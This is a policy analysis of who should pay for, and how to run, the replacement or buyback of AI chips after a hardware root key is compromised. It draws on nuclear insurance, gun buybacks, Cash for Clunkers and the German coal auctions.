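Paying owners the value of their used chips is the strongest option. It follows the usual American measure of compensation, and the $7.4 billion that owners would have to cover falls within the estimated benefit to those who had planned to upgrade in two years. It also adapts easily to other failures. For example, if a government agency had lost the key, the government would pay the $11.1 billion. Owners who had no plans to upgrade would do worse, and some would need help raising the money for their share.

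Any arrangement that makes the chipmaker pay gives it a reason to keep a leak secret, and outsiders may have no way of finding out. RSA took about three months to offer new tokens after the theft, even though its bill was tiny by comparison. A law could reduce the bill for a company that reported a leak promptly and remove any liability cap for one that concealed it. A 10% reduction in the $11.1 billion bill would be worth $1.1 billion.

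## How could the money be raised?

Whoever pays would have to raise the money quickly. If a quarter of Nvidia's output went to replacements, replacing the reference fleet would cost about $1.2 billion a week for 15 weeks. If all of Nvidia's output did, the full $18.5 billion would be due in about four weeks.

An authority can collect the money before a key fails or raise it afterwards. Money collected in advance is ready when owners need it, but nobody knows how much to collect, and most of it will probably sit unused. Raising it afterwards costs nothing if no key fails, and the authority will know roughly how much it needs. But owners have to wait, and whoever was supposed to pay may no longer be able or willing to.

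### A levy on each chip

A levy is a charge on every new chip, which the chipmaker pays into a fund. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a compromise that costs $100 billion, about the price of replacing every Blackwell sold by late October 2025. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. Nvidia was then selling Blackwells at a rate of 3.55 million a year, so the levy would be about $280 a chip:

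0.01 × $100 billion / 3.55 million = $282

That is less than 1% of the price of a B200. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could probably add it to the price without losing sales, so buyers would pay most of it.

The 1% is only an assumption, and the levy rises in proportion to it.

| Yearly chance of a $100 billion compromise | Expected cost per year | Levy per chip | Share of B200 price |
|---|---|---|---|
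| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $28 | 0.1% |
| 1% | $1 billion | $280 | 0.8% |
| 5% | $5 billion | $1,410 | 3.8% |
| 10% | $10 billion | $2,820 | 7.6% |

Nobody has the data to choose between these rows. Uncertainty about the number of chips matters much less, since most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges span only about a factor of two. The levy would also have to grow with the fleet. Covering a 1% risk for the $250 billion to $300 billion of Blackwells sold by July 2026 would take $370 to $540 a chip at that year's higher output.

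The larger problem is that a levy raises money slowly. A levy of $280 would raise $1 billion in the first year, enough to buy 27,000 B200s. If the key failed at that point, 99% of the bill would be unfunded. After five years the fund would hold a little over $5 billion, but many of the chips it was meant to replace would be near the end of their lives.

Collecting the full $100 billion within five years would take a levy of about $5,600 a chip, or 15% of the price of a B200. If the key failed at the end of the first year, the fund would hold only a fifth of that amount. There is also a 95% chance that no key would fail in those five years, in which case buyers would have paid $100 billion for a replacement that wasn't needed in that time.

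The fund could instead borrow after a failure and repay the loan from later levies. At 5% interest over 20 years, borrowing $100 billion would cost $8.0 billion a year, or about $2,260 a chip at the same rate of sales. The FCC similarly borrowed from the Treasury and repaid the loan from a spectrum auction. However, borrowing would make future buyers pay for chips they never owned, and repayment would depend on sales holding up after a failure that might drive customers away.

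### A bond from the chipmaker

A bond makes the chipmaker put up money, or a binding promise of money, before it sells any chips. If the key fails and the company does not replace the chips, the authority collects on the bond.

The simplest version is a deposit of government debt, which earns interest but ties up the company's money. If the company could have earned five percentage points more elsewhere, a deposit of $18.5 billion would cost it $925 million a year. That is five times the expected yearly loss on the reference fleet at a 1% risk. Nvidia could not cover the $100 billion case this way, because its cash and securities total little more than half that amount.

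A surety bond is cheaper. For a yearly fee, a bank or insurer promises to pay if the chipmaker does not, and can then reclaim the money from the chipmaker. At an illustrative fee of 1%, a $5 billion bond would cost $50 million a year. The chipmaker still bears the loss unless it goes bankrupt and cannot repay the surety.

A surety bond is most useful for small chipmakers, because a replacement order could bankrupt them. That risk also means they would pay the highest fees. Nvidia would pay little for a bond, but it hardly needs one for the reference fleet.

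### Why insurers would struggle

Suppose the reference fleet is split among 1,000 owners, each with 500 B200s worth $18.5 million in total and a 1% chance a year of losing them. If the losses are independent, like most house fires, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. There would be more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years, so $370 million would almost always cover a year's claims.

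If all the chips share a root key, the average yearly cost is still $185 million, but the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. It needs access to $18.5 billion, 50 times as much. If that capital costs an extra five percentage points a year, as in the bond example, the premium has to be about $1.1 billion a year to cover an expected loss of $185 million. An insurer with many unrelated policies could charge less, because the same capital could back all of them.

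Insurers would also have no past claims to base a price on, and they would have to trust the chipmaker's own description of its vault. They might refuse to cover theft by a foreign government, which is one of the more likely ways to lose a key. Private insurance would probably work better for smaller losses, such as income lost during a ten-day swap or a failure confined to one small batch.

### The nuclear example

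The nuclear power industry in the United States also faces rare and very large losses. Ordinary property and liability policies there exclude nuclear accidents, and a single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the liability cover. It offers at most $500 million per site, which would pay for less than 3% of the reference fleet.

Congress dealt with the rest in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides coverage in layers. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

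1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 covered reactors then contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total. A 5% surcharge can bring the first two layers to about $16.3 billion.
3. Above that, Congress decides whether to pay more. The Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The first layer of nuclear insurance is cheap. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so they do not have to set aside $15 billion in advance.

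But the second layer would take more than six years to pay out in full, because owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, or about $2.3 billion a year in total. Payouts also can't exceed 15% of the money until a federal court approves a plan for who gets paid first.

The insurers responded quickly to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses. But the insurance pools paid only about $71 million for that accident, and no American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how reliably owners would pay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a review by congressional auditors, examined the rules for plants owned by limited liability companies, which generally shield their parent companies from the plants' debts.

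The cover could also be too small. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90 billion. Cover for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. Critics call the Act a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that it gives victims an assured source of money, which they might not have if they had to sue.

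### A shared pool for chips

An AI chip pool could use the same layers, but it would need different members. Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design most of the world's AI computing power, and five is too few to spread the risk well. Nvidia would pay for most of its own failures if the companies contributed in proportion to sales, while equal contributions would mean AMD was paying to replace chips for Nvidia's customers.

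A pool of chip owners would be broader. Suppose it covered ten million chips and owners owed up to $1,500 per chip after a failure. The pool could raise $15 billion, about four fifths of the cost of the reference fleet, and 95% of the contributions would be for chips with uncompromised keys. If owners paid at the pace of the nuclear scheme, raising the full amount would take over six years, so a bank or treasury would have to advance the money.

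The pool would fail if one key covered every Blackwell, because most members would be waiting for new chips just as their own bills arrived. After a nuclear accident, most other reactors normally keep earning money, but a compromised root key can affect every chip that shares it at once.

### Government money

A government can appropriate the money after a failure, which puts the risk on taxpayers. This can cover a bill of almost any size, but only if the legislature agrees, and that can take years. Small American carriers, for example, waited four years for Congress to fill the gap in their funding.

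A loan guarantee needs less public money. The government promises to repay the lender if the owner cannot, so the owner can borrow at a lower interest rate. In the arrangement that leaves owners to pay $7.4 billion, the government could guarantee loans for the whole amount. If owners defaulted on a fifth of the loans and the government recovered half of the defaulted amount by selling their new chips, it would lose $740 million. A guarantee suits owners who can afford their share over several years but not all at once, and it does little for a company that was already failing.

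Guaranteeing the chipmaker's liability is riskier, because the company would have less reason to protect its keys. The US Department of Energy covers the full nuclear liability of the contractors who run its sites, and it limits the same problem with fines for safety violations. Contractors' staff and directors can also face criminal charges for deliberate violations.

The most practical approach is probably to charge a small levy and pass a law, before any failure, that lets the authority borrow from the treasury and repay the loan from higher levies. Buyers would pay little while the keys were safe, and the authority could start paying owners after a failure without waiting for a vote.

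### When the chips are collateral

Many owners will already owe money on the chips they have to surrender. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) forecasts more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029, including debt on data centres. Lenders usually advance 70% to 80% of the equipment's value. They want a project to generate at least 1.3 times the cash it needs for interest and repayments, so its cash can fall by about 23% before it misses a payment.

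Lenders look mainly to the customer's contract for repayment. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes their claim on the hardware as more of an extra safeguard. In March 2026, the AI cloud company CoreWeave obtained an $8.5 billion loan. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) calls it the first investment-grade financing of its kind. According to Nishball and colleagues, CoreWeave paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part, compared with about 10% on its unsecured bonds, because Meta backed the loan.

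A replacement order puts the customer contract at risk as well as the chips. Clifford Chance warns that customers may have the right to stop paying if service falls below the agreed level. A ten-day swap would cost about 11% of a quarter's revenue, which most projects could absorb, but a 90-day shutdown would cost nearly all of it. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a separate loan of up to $3.1 billion, requires a reserve equal to three months' interest but only one month's scheduled repayments, so the reserve would run out before a 90-day shutdown ended.

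The lost income could also be larger than the earlier estimates, which used a rental price of $3 an hour. Nvidia cites cloud prices of $5.30 to $7.05 an hour for a B200. At those prices, the lost income from a ten-day swap of the reference fleet would be $640 million to $850 million instead of $360 million. Prices are lower on long contracts, and Nishball and colleagues put a six-year fixed price for a GB300 at about $4 an hour.

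The borrower might have to use the compensation to repay its loan. CoreWeave's loan agreement has a repayment clause for events that leave equipment damaged, destroyed or unfit for its intended use "for any reason whatsoever". A leaked key alone might not qualify, because the chips could still serve customers, but a legal ban on using them probably would. The proceeds can include insurance settlements and condemnation awards, the payments a government makes when it takes property. The borrower must put money covered by the clause towards the loan within five business days, except for amounts below $20 million from one event or $40 million in a year. Some loan agreements let the borrower buy replacement equipment instead, so an authority would need to check each owner's terms before paying.

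Suppose an owner bought B200s with a five-year loan for 71.42% of the price, the same share of equipment costs as in CoreWeave's agreement. If the owner repays the loan evenly, they still owe about $18,500 per chip after 18 months. The table shows what happens if the lender takes its share of the compensation first and the owner can get a new loan on the same terms.

| Compensation per chip | Lender receives | Owner keeps | Owner's own cash needed for a new B200 |
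|---|---|---|---|
| $14,800 (40% of new price) | $14,800 | $0 | $14,300, including $3,700 still owed |
| $22,200 (60%) | $18,500 | $3,700 | $6,900 |
| $37,000 (100%) | $18,500 | $18,500 | $0 |

A scheme that pays fair value for used chips could therefore leave an owner with very little money for new ones. New lenders might also be more cautious after a compromise. If they lent only half the price, the owner in the middle row would need $14,800 a chip instead of $6,900.

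Delivering new chips instead of cash would avoid much of this. The clause in CoreWeave's agreement covers cash that the borrower actually receives, and the lenders' claim extends to equipment the borrower acquires later. The loan could probably continue with the new chips as collateral if the lenders agreed to release the old ones.

Lenders who refused to cooperate would gain little by seizing compromised chips, since the order would presumably apply to the lenders too. They would be better off if they also had a claim on the site. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) points out that scarce power and ready-to-use sites can remain valuable even when the hardware needs replacing.

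### Nvidia's leasing plans

In a lease, one company owns the chips and another uses them. Tom's Hardware reported on an earlier deal in which a specially created company would borrow about $12 billion, buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

In August 2026 Nvidia announced plans to extend this kind of financing with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, aiming to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time (Nvidia, 2026). The firms had signed only preliminary agreements, and Fortune (2026) noted that the details of each deal were still unknown.

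Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* describes the expected structure, in which a finance company buys the chips and repays its debt with the rent from users. Investors who accept the first losses earn more than those who want more safety. In some cases, Nvidia may also support the chips' value at the end of a lease, for up to 25% of a project.

All of this depends on old chips staying useful. Lenders have typically wanted their money back within three to five years, but Nvidia argues that the A100, launched in 2020, is on course to stay in use for nearly a decade. It also reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some lenders already accept part of this argument. CoreWeave (2026) announced a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, although the customer contracts backing it average only three.

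The rental prices are good evidence that old chips hold their value in a shortage, but little evidence of what would happen in a glut. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) lists developments that could reduce demand, such as much more efficient AI models or political limits on data centres. A failed root key would lower chip values more abruptly than either, because a replacement order could make a chip almost worthless to its owner overnight.

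Nvidia's support would then be least dependable when investors most needed it. If Nvidia had promised to cover 25% of the value of every chip in the reference fleet, and the promise applied to replacement orders, it would owe up to $4.6 billion on top of any bill for new chips. The same promise on the full $500 billion would come to $125 billion, more than Nvidia's profit in its last full financial year. Nvidia plans to offer support only in some cases, so its actual exposure should be much smaller.

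If the chips are leased, compensation would normally go to the finance company that owns them rather than the company that uses them. Pinsent Masons warns users not to assume they can claim on Nvidia's guarantee, which protects the investors. Unless the lease provides for replacement chips or a pause in rent, the user could still be paying for chips it has had to give back.

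## How could a buyback or trade-in be designed?

Raising the money achieves little unless owners hand over their chips. A buyback pays them cash, and a trade-in gives them a new chip or credit towards one. Either way, an owner will compare the offer with the chip's hold-out value, which is what the compromised chip is worth to them if they keep it.

For most owners, the hold-out value is what the chip would earn over the rest of its life, after running costs. At the illustrative rent of $3 an hour, a B200 that never sits idle brings in about $26,000 a year, so a busy chip can easily be worth more to its owner than the going price for a used one. The hold-out value is even higher for an owner who wants to do work that the built-in rules prohibited. Nvidia could lower this value, at little cost to the scheme, by refusing to repair or support the old chips after a deadline.

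### When an owner would surrender a chip

An owner who keeps a chip past the deadline risks a penalty. The expected penalty is the chance that the authority finds the chip multiplied by what the owner would then lose, including the chip itself. An owner who cares only about money will accept cash if:

payment ≥ hold-out value − expected penalty

For a trade-in, the condition becomes:

value of new chip − cost of disruption ≥ hold-out value − expected penalty

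Suppose, with invented numbers, that a B200 has a hold-out value of $30,000. The authority has a 10% chance of finding the chip, and the owner would lose $37,000 if it did. The expected penalty is $3,700, so the owner wants at least $26,300 to give up the chip. A cash offer of $22,200, or 60% of the price of a new chip, is $4,100 too low, and the owner keeps the chip.

Suppose the authority offers a new B200 instead. It is worth $37,000 to the owner, and the swap costs $2,000 in labour and lost work, so the offer is worth a net $35,000 and the owner accepts.

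The trade-in works here mainly because it is more generous. A cash payment of $26,300 would also have worked and cost the scheme $10,700 less. But a trade-in has an advantage in a shortage, because an owner with cash still has to wait for a chip. If having a chip now is worth $50,000 to the owner, the scheme can give the owner that value for $37,000.

Better detection can be cheaper than either. A large domestic cloud company might face a 90% chance of discovery, which raises the expected penalty to $33,300. It would then surrender its chips without a payment, though the government might still owe it compensation. If the chance is only 1%, the expected penalty is $370, and the owner's decision depends almost entirely on the payment. The size of the payment therefore matters most for chips that the authority would struggle to find.

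If the chips are leased, a scheme that paid only the finance company would give the user, who physically holds the chips, little reason to cooperate.

### Choosing the offer

An authority would not know each owner's hold-out value, the lowest price the owner would accept after allowing for penalties. Suppose the reference fleet has five groups of owners, each with 100,000 chips, and their hold-out values are $10,000, $15,000, $20,000, $25,000 and $30,000 a chip. Paying each group its hold-out value would cost $10 billion, but owners have no reason to reveal these values.

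The table compares six designs using these invented minimums. The one-for-one trade-in uses the estimated price of a B200. The trade-in by computing power assumes a new chip that costs $60,000 and has twice the computing power of a B200.

| Design | Cost | Speed | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $30,000 | $15 billion | Quick to start | Same payment for old and new chips |
| Price falling with age | $10–15 billion | Slower, because the authority must confirm ages | Owners of newer chips get more |
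| Price falling with time, from $30,000 | About $15 billion | Fastest, if collection keeps up | Owners can lose money in a queue |
| One-for-one trade-in | $18.5 billion | Depends on supply of new chips | Owners of the oldest chips gain most |
| Trade-in by computing power | $15 billion | Depends on supply, but needs fewer chips | Owners keep their capacity but may lose memory |
| Auction | $10–15 billion | Weeks for each round | Owners get different payments for identical chips |

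A fixed price either overpays some owners or is too low for others to accept. At $22,200, the first three groups would surrender 300,000 chips for $6.7 billion, and the other 200,000 would stay in use.

Australia's latest gun buyback uses fixed prices. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, the state of New South Wales limited how many guns most licence holders could own. It pays A$450 for a surplus air rifle and up to A$1,000 for other guns, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*. From early 2027, owners of guns worth more than A$3,000 can pay for a valuation and receive up to A$10,000. The owner of a rifle worth A$2,500 would therefore get at most A$1,000.

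The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* also advises anyone who wants a valuation not to surrender their gun yet. A chip scheme should set all its prices before it opens, or owners of the most valuable chips will have good reason to wait.

Age is easier to judge for chips than for guns, because Nvidia knows when it shipped each one. If the payment fell by a fifth of the new price each year, the owner of an 18-month-old B200 would get $25,900. Paying less for older chips saves money only if their owners would accept less. In a shortage, a two-year-old chip with a good rental contract may be worth as much to its owner as a new one.

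If the buyback price falls over time, it has to fall quickly enough to give owners a reason to hurry. A busy B200 earns about $2,200 a month, so cutting the payment by $1,000 a month would not be enough. The authority would also have to collect chips as fast as owners offered them. In the first month of its gun buyback, New South Wales received 1,949 guns and applications to surrender 8,946 more (Xinhua, *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme*, 2026). Only six police stations were accepting guns at first (The Queenslander, *Buyback bookings*, 2026). If the price had been falling, owners would have lost money while waiting for an appointment. Setting each payment by the date of application would prevent that.

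Raising the price over time would be a mistake because it rewards waiting. Australia's federal government agreed to pay half the cost of the gun buyback in New South Wales, but the Australian Capital Territory negotiated for longer and got 75%, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026). Large chip owners could try the same tactic. An authority could discourage them by promising early participants any better terms it later gave to others, which would make every concession far more expensive.

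One-for-one trade-ins are simple but can be very generous, since a B200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. The authority could instead match the computing power of the chips handed in and let owners pay for any extra chips they want.

### Paying for upgrades that were already planned

In the summer of 2009, the United States ran a large car trade-in program, "Cash for Clunkers", which gave owners $3,500 or $4,500 towards a more efficient new car when they traded in an old one. The government approved 677,842 trade-ins with an average credit of about $4,200, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned from Cash for Clunkers Program* (2010). The reference fleet contains fewer accelerators than that, but a B200 costs almost nine times the average credit.

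Much of the money went to people who would have bought a car anyway. Gayer and Parker (2013), in *Cash for Clunkers*, drew on several studies to estimate that the programme led to about 380,000 extra sales, or 56% of the total. Even those buyers had only bought sooner than they otherwise would have. By June 2010, ten months after the programme ended, people in cities with many eligible cars had bought almost the same number of new cars as people in cities with few.

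In *Cash for Corollas*, Hoekstra, Puller and West (2017) used the programme's eligibility rules to estimate what households would have done without the subsidy. They estimated that more than half of the subsidies went to households that would have bought a new car during the same two months anyway, and that the rest bought theirs no more than eight months early.

The later studies, which compared actual sales, are more convincing than the estimate from the agency that ran the programme, which credited it with 88% of the sales. The agency based its estimate on a survey of buyers. GAO warned that the survey might be unreliable, and only 21% of participants completed it fully and accurately.

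Early purchases would be less of a problem in a chip scheme, because the aim is to remove the old chips sooner. But the authority might pay as much for a chip that its owner would have retired in eight months as for one that would have stayed in service for four years, and gain only eight months of extra safety. To avoid this, the authority could ask owners for signed purchase orders and retirement plans from before the failure. It could then monitor the chips due to leave service soon and spend its money on the rest.

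The car programme also ran out of money almost immediately. Officials had expected 3,000 claims a day but received 22,400 a day in the first ten days, and Congress had to triple the budget. When the programme closed two months early, dealers were still waiting for payment on 649,522 claims. The agency brought in more than 7,000 workers from other agencies and contractors to help.

A chip authority could forecast its costs better because it would have a rough count of the fleet. If money or new chips are short, it should still avoid paying owners first come, first served, because the first applicants would probably be the companies with the most administrative staff. Assigning each owner a date would let the authority start with the most dangerous chips.

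### Auctions and Germany's coal plants

In an auction, owners would state the payment they wanted, and the authority would accept the lowest bids until it had enough chips. Germany used this method to close coal-fired power stations. In the first round, it sought 4,000 megawatts of closures and set a maximum price of €165,000 per megawatt. Operators offered more capacity than it sought, and the winning bids averaged €66,259 per megawatt, according to *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020), an announcement by the energy regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The state paid €317 million for closures that would have cost €790 million at the maximum price.

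Each winner was paid what it bid, from €6,047 to €150,000 per megawatt, so one operator got about 25 times as much as another for the same capacity. An operator that expects to be paid its own bid also has a reason to ask for more than the least it would accept, although competition limits how much more.

The regulator ranked bids by price divided by the plant's past carbon emissions per megawatt, so a dirtier plant could win with a higher bid. A chip authority could similarly rank bids by price per unit of computing power and favor large clusters.

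In the second round, operators again offered to close more coal capacity than the regulator wanted, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Competition faded in the third round, which attracted too few bids. Germany still expected to meet its target for that round, partly because operators were closing or converting other plants outside the scheme, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021).

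In the seventh and last round, the regulator sought 542 megawatts and received bids for only about 280. It accepted all of them, at €45,000 to €85,200 per megawatt. To make up the shortfall, it banned an older plant from burning coal and paid its operator nothing (Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023)). From 2027, it will close the remaining plants covered by the scheme in the same way, oldest first.

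The highest winning bid fell from €150,000 in the first round to €85,200 in the last, and compensation then ended, so operators had good reason to accept payment while it was available. Over the seven rounds, 41 plants with about 10.7 gigawatts of capacity won payments, while three plants with 1.4 gigawatts received bans without compensation.

An auction for chips would probably have less competition. In the earlier example, five companies hold half of the reference fleet. An authority that wanted 400,000 of the 500,000 chips would have to buy from at least three of those five, even if every small owner sold. Each of the five could guess this and bid high, so the authority would need a firm maximum price.

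An auction also buys first from the owners who value their chips least. The owners who most want to avoid the built-in rules could bid high or not at all. An auction is therefore best as a first stage, followed by an order with a deadline. The German approach of ending compensation would be harder to copy in the United States, where the Constitution might require the government to pay for chips it takes.

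Germany also made an exception for plants essential to the electricity grid. They left the market but stayed available for emergencies. A chip authority could likewise let chips that run an essential service keep operating under close monitoring until their replacements were working.

### Knowing which chips are missing

Without a register, an authority cannot tell how well its scheme has worked. After the Port Arthur massacre in 1996, Australia banned most self-loading guns and pump-action shotguns and paid people to surrender them. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns for A$304 million, an average of A$475 each, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). Officials had estimated that owners held about 1.5 million of these guns, but some states kept no register and nobody trusted the figure. In a survey three quarters of the way through the scheme,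 27% of people who had owned a banned gun said they still had one.

The Australian Capital Territory did have a register, which listed about 3,800 banned guns. By the end of the scheme, police knew that 144 of them were missing and which 137 people were responsible. But people surrendered 5,380 guns in the territory, so a good many had not been on the register.

New Zealand had an even larger gap in its records when it banned similar guns in 2019. Police had estimated that there were between 55,000 and 240,000, and owners handed in or modified 61,332 (1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020)), so the scheme might have reached nearly all of them or only about a quarter.

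A chip authority would start with better information, because Nvidia's records should contain the serial number and first buyer of every chip. Buyers may since have resold or moved their chips, so the authority would need to make current owners register their chips before it paid anyone. It could then compare the registrations with Nvidia's records and investigate the differences.

The long-term results of the Australian scheme are mixed. The NSW Government cites research that found 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the 1996 reforms, none in the decade after, and a faster decline in gun deaths after the reforms. It acknowledges that other factors could have contributed. Australians now legally own 4.1 million guns, more than before the buyback, because they could keep buying types that remained legal. A chip buyback should reduce the compromised fleet more permanently, since no factory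 would make more chips with the failed key.

### Broken chips and false claims

Owners would be most willing to give up chips they do not use. A dead B200 is worth almost nothing to keep, so a $22,200 payment for it would be nearly all profit. Similarly, gun owners in New South Wales who have too many guns can choose which to surrender, and the fixed prices encourage them to give up the cheapest.

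Cash for Clunkers accepted only drivable cars that had been registered and insured for the previous year. A chip scheme could require each chip to pass a test showing that it works, and ask for power or billing records that show regular use. It should still collect dead chips, since someone might repair them or strip them for parts, but pay only their scrap value. It could also hold back a fifth of the money until the owner has accounted for every chip registered at the site.

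Counterfeit claims would be harder to spot than usual, because the failed key may let an owner install firmware that reports a false serial number. Inspectors should therefore run the test on their own equipment and measure speed and memory, which would expose an older chip labeled as a B200. They could also compare the package markings with Nvidia's records.

To prevent double payments, the register should close each serial number as soon as the owner surrenders the chip. The car programme's computer system checked that nobody had already claimed for the same vehicle. Auditors found 970 duplicate records but no duplicate payments (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Program*, 2010). They also found more than 23,000 invalid vehicle numbers, mostly typing mistakes by dealers, so scanning chips would be better than typing in their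 numbers.

The car agency reviewed every claim twice. Of 690,114 applications, it rejected or dealers withdrew 12,272, according to NHTSA (2010). The auditors estimated that 3.3% of the deals it approved, representing almost $94 million in payments, lacked at least one required document. Missing paperwork does not prove fraud. The same share of $18.5 billion would be about $610 million.

The scheme would also have to define what it was buying. Australia's 1996 law covered newly banned guns, but people also surrendered machine guns and rocket launchers that had been illegal for years. One dealer claimed and received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. Officials paid at least A$7.5 million for guns and parts the law did not cover, and Parliament had to change the law afterwards. A chip scheme needs to decide in advance whether to pay for spare modules, unsold stock and chips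 whose holders cannot prove that they own them.

The price for a given type of chip should be the same everywhere. In the Australian scheme, the Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for old aircraft cannon, while Queensland paid about A$2,500 for the same type. Chips are much easier to move than cannon, so owners would soon send them to whichever office paid most.

Destruction was the weakest part of the car programme. Dealers ruined each engine with a chemical solution, but disposal yards then had up to 270 days to crush or shred the car. Auditors visited 22 yards and found that seven had not reported to the national database as required. One of the seven held 357 cars from the programme and was unaware of the database.

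A chip authority should have an inspector watch a technician physically disable each chip at the data centre before it leaves. Shredding can follow within days. If replacement took 15 weeks and an inspector could test 100 chips a day and witness their destruction, the reference fleet would need about 50 inspectors, not counting travel. The rate is a guess, but even several hundred inspectors would add little to the total cost.

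One organisation should pay for the chips and another should destroy them, so that no office can buy a chip and then resell it. Australia planned its latest gun buyback this way, with state governments collecting the guns and federal police destroying them, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*.

If owners received new chips before returning the old ones, some might try to keep both. The authority could take a deposit, much as Intel asked for credit card numbers when it replaced Pentiums. If the new chips used Petrie's licensing design, the regulator could also issue short-term licences at first and renew them only after an inspector had confirmed that the old chips were gone.

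### Payments that reward a compromise

A generous scheme could make a compromise profitable for chip owners. Suppose a used B200 was worth $22,200 before the failure. An owner who received a new one, worth $35,000 after disruption, would gain $12,800. For 50,000 chips, the gain would be $640 million, a strong motive to exploit a flaw or bribe someone who guards the key. Refusing to pay owners who cause a compromise would help only if the authority could identify them.

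A more reliable remedy is to pay no more than the chip was worth before anyone knew about the failure. Australia's 1996 gun buyback based its payments on prices in March of that year, the month before the Port Arthur massacre. In a trade-in, if the replacement chip is better than the original, the authority could charge the owner for the improvement.

A buyback or trade-in should only accept chips owned before a cut-off date, or speculators would buy old chips to trade them in. People can react to a new policy well before it takes effect. In the month after the premier of New South Wales announced plans for stricter gun laws, applications for new licences were 71% higher than a year earlier, according to The Nightly's *Gun licence applications explode after Bondi terror attack crackdown*.

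However, limiting the payment makes owners less willing to surrender their chips. In the first example, the owner refused $22,200, the full value of the used chip. Raising the offer would again reward causing a compromise, so the authority would instead have to increase the expected penalty to at least $7,800. Since an owner who keeps a chip stands to lose $37,000 if caught, the authority would have to find at least 21% of the chips that owners try to keep.

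## Would owners abroad hand over their chips?

A US authority could easily reach most of the owners of a fleet like the B200s. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle own around 60% of all Nvidia computing power. Their share of the world's AI computing power is probably higher, because Google and Amazon also own many chips they designed themselves. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips, roughly 3% of the total, and CoreWeave had about 852,000.

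If 550,000 is 3%, the total is about 18 million, which allows a rough estimate of China's share. Epoch's median estimate for Nvidia's official sales to Chinese customers since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of that total. It estimates that smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million in 2024 and 2025, or 2% to 9%. China may have more smuggled Nvidia computing power than legally bought.

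Smaller cloud companies probably own most of the rest. Many are outside the United States, but Epoch knows of no full breakdown. One clue is that 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects meant to give a country its own computing power. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as its main sovereign AI customers.

On these shares, the five large US companies would own about 300,000 of the 500,000 B200s in the reference fleet, and smugglers would have taken 10,000 to 45,000 to China. Few if any would be there legally, because US export rules barred B200 sales to Chinese customers. These figures count chips by owner, so they don't show how many of the 300,000 are outside the US.

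### What a refusal would cost the owner

Like an owner at home, an owner abroad compares the offer with the chip's hold-out value minus the expected penalty. But an American court usually can't fine a company with no business in the United States, and inspectors can't enter its buildings without the host country's permission, so the main penalty left is losing access to new chips.

Suppose a foreign cloud company has 10,000 compromised B200s, each with a hold-out value of $30,000. It plans to buy 30,000 new American chips and expects to make $10,000 on each. If refusing to surrender the old chips meant it couldn't buy the new ones, it would lose $300 million in expected profit, or $30,000 for every old chip.

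| Owner's position | Loss per old chip if it refuses | Lowest payment it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Needs new American chips | $30,000 | $0 |
| Could make 60% of the profit with other chips | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Already barred from buying American chips | $0 | $30,000 |

Owners in the top two rows would accept $22,200, the assumed value of a used B200, but the owner in the bottom row would not. Export controls have put many Chinese owners close to the bottom row, and China's own chipmakers are trying to move the rest to the middle row. Tighter controls on a country also leave the United States with less that it can threaten to withhold.

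Nvidia could also stop supplying software updates and spare parts, but that would work slowly. A chip keeps running without updates, and a leaked root key could let owners sign their own updates. If 5% of the chips failed permanently each year and the owner could get no replacements, 86% would still be working after three years.

Customers might have more influence. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft in September 2025. A customer of that size could refuse to renew until its supplier surrendered its compromised chips, and lenders could set a similar condition. Financial sanctions would be a harsher threat, though they would worry a company that borrows in dollars much more than a smuggler who trades through shell companies.

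### Export licences

The United States already uses future chip sales to influence what owners do with the chips they have. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export limits by renting chips in other countries.

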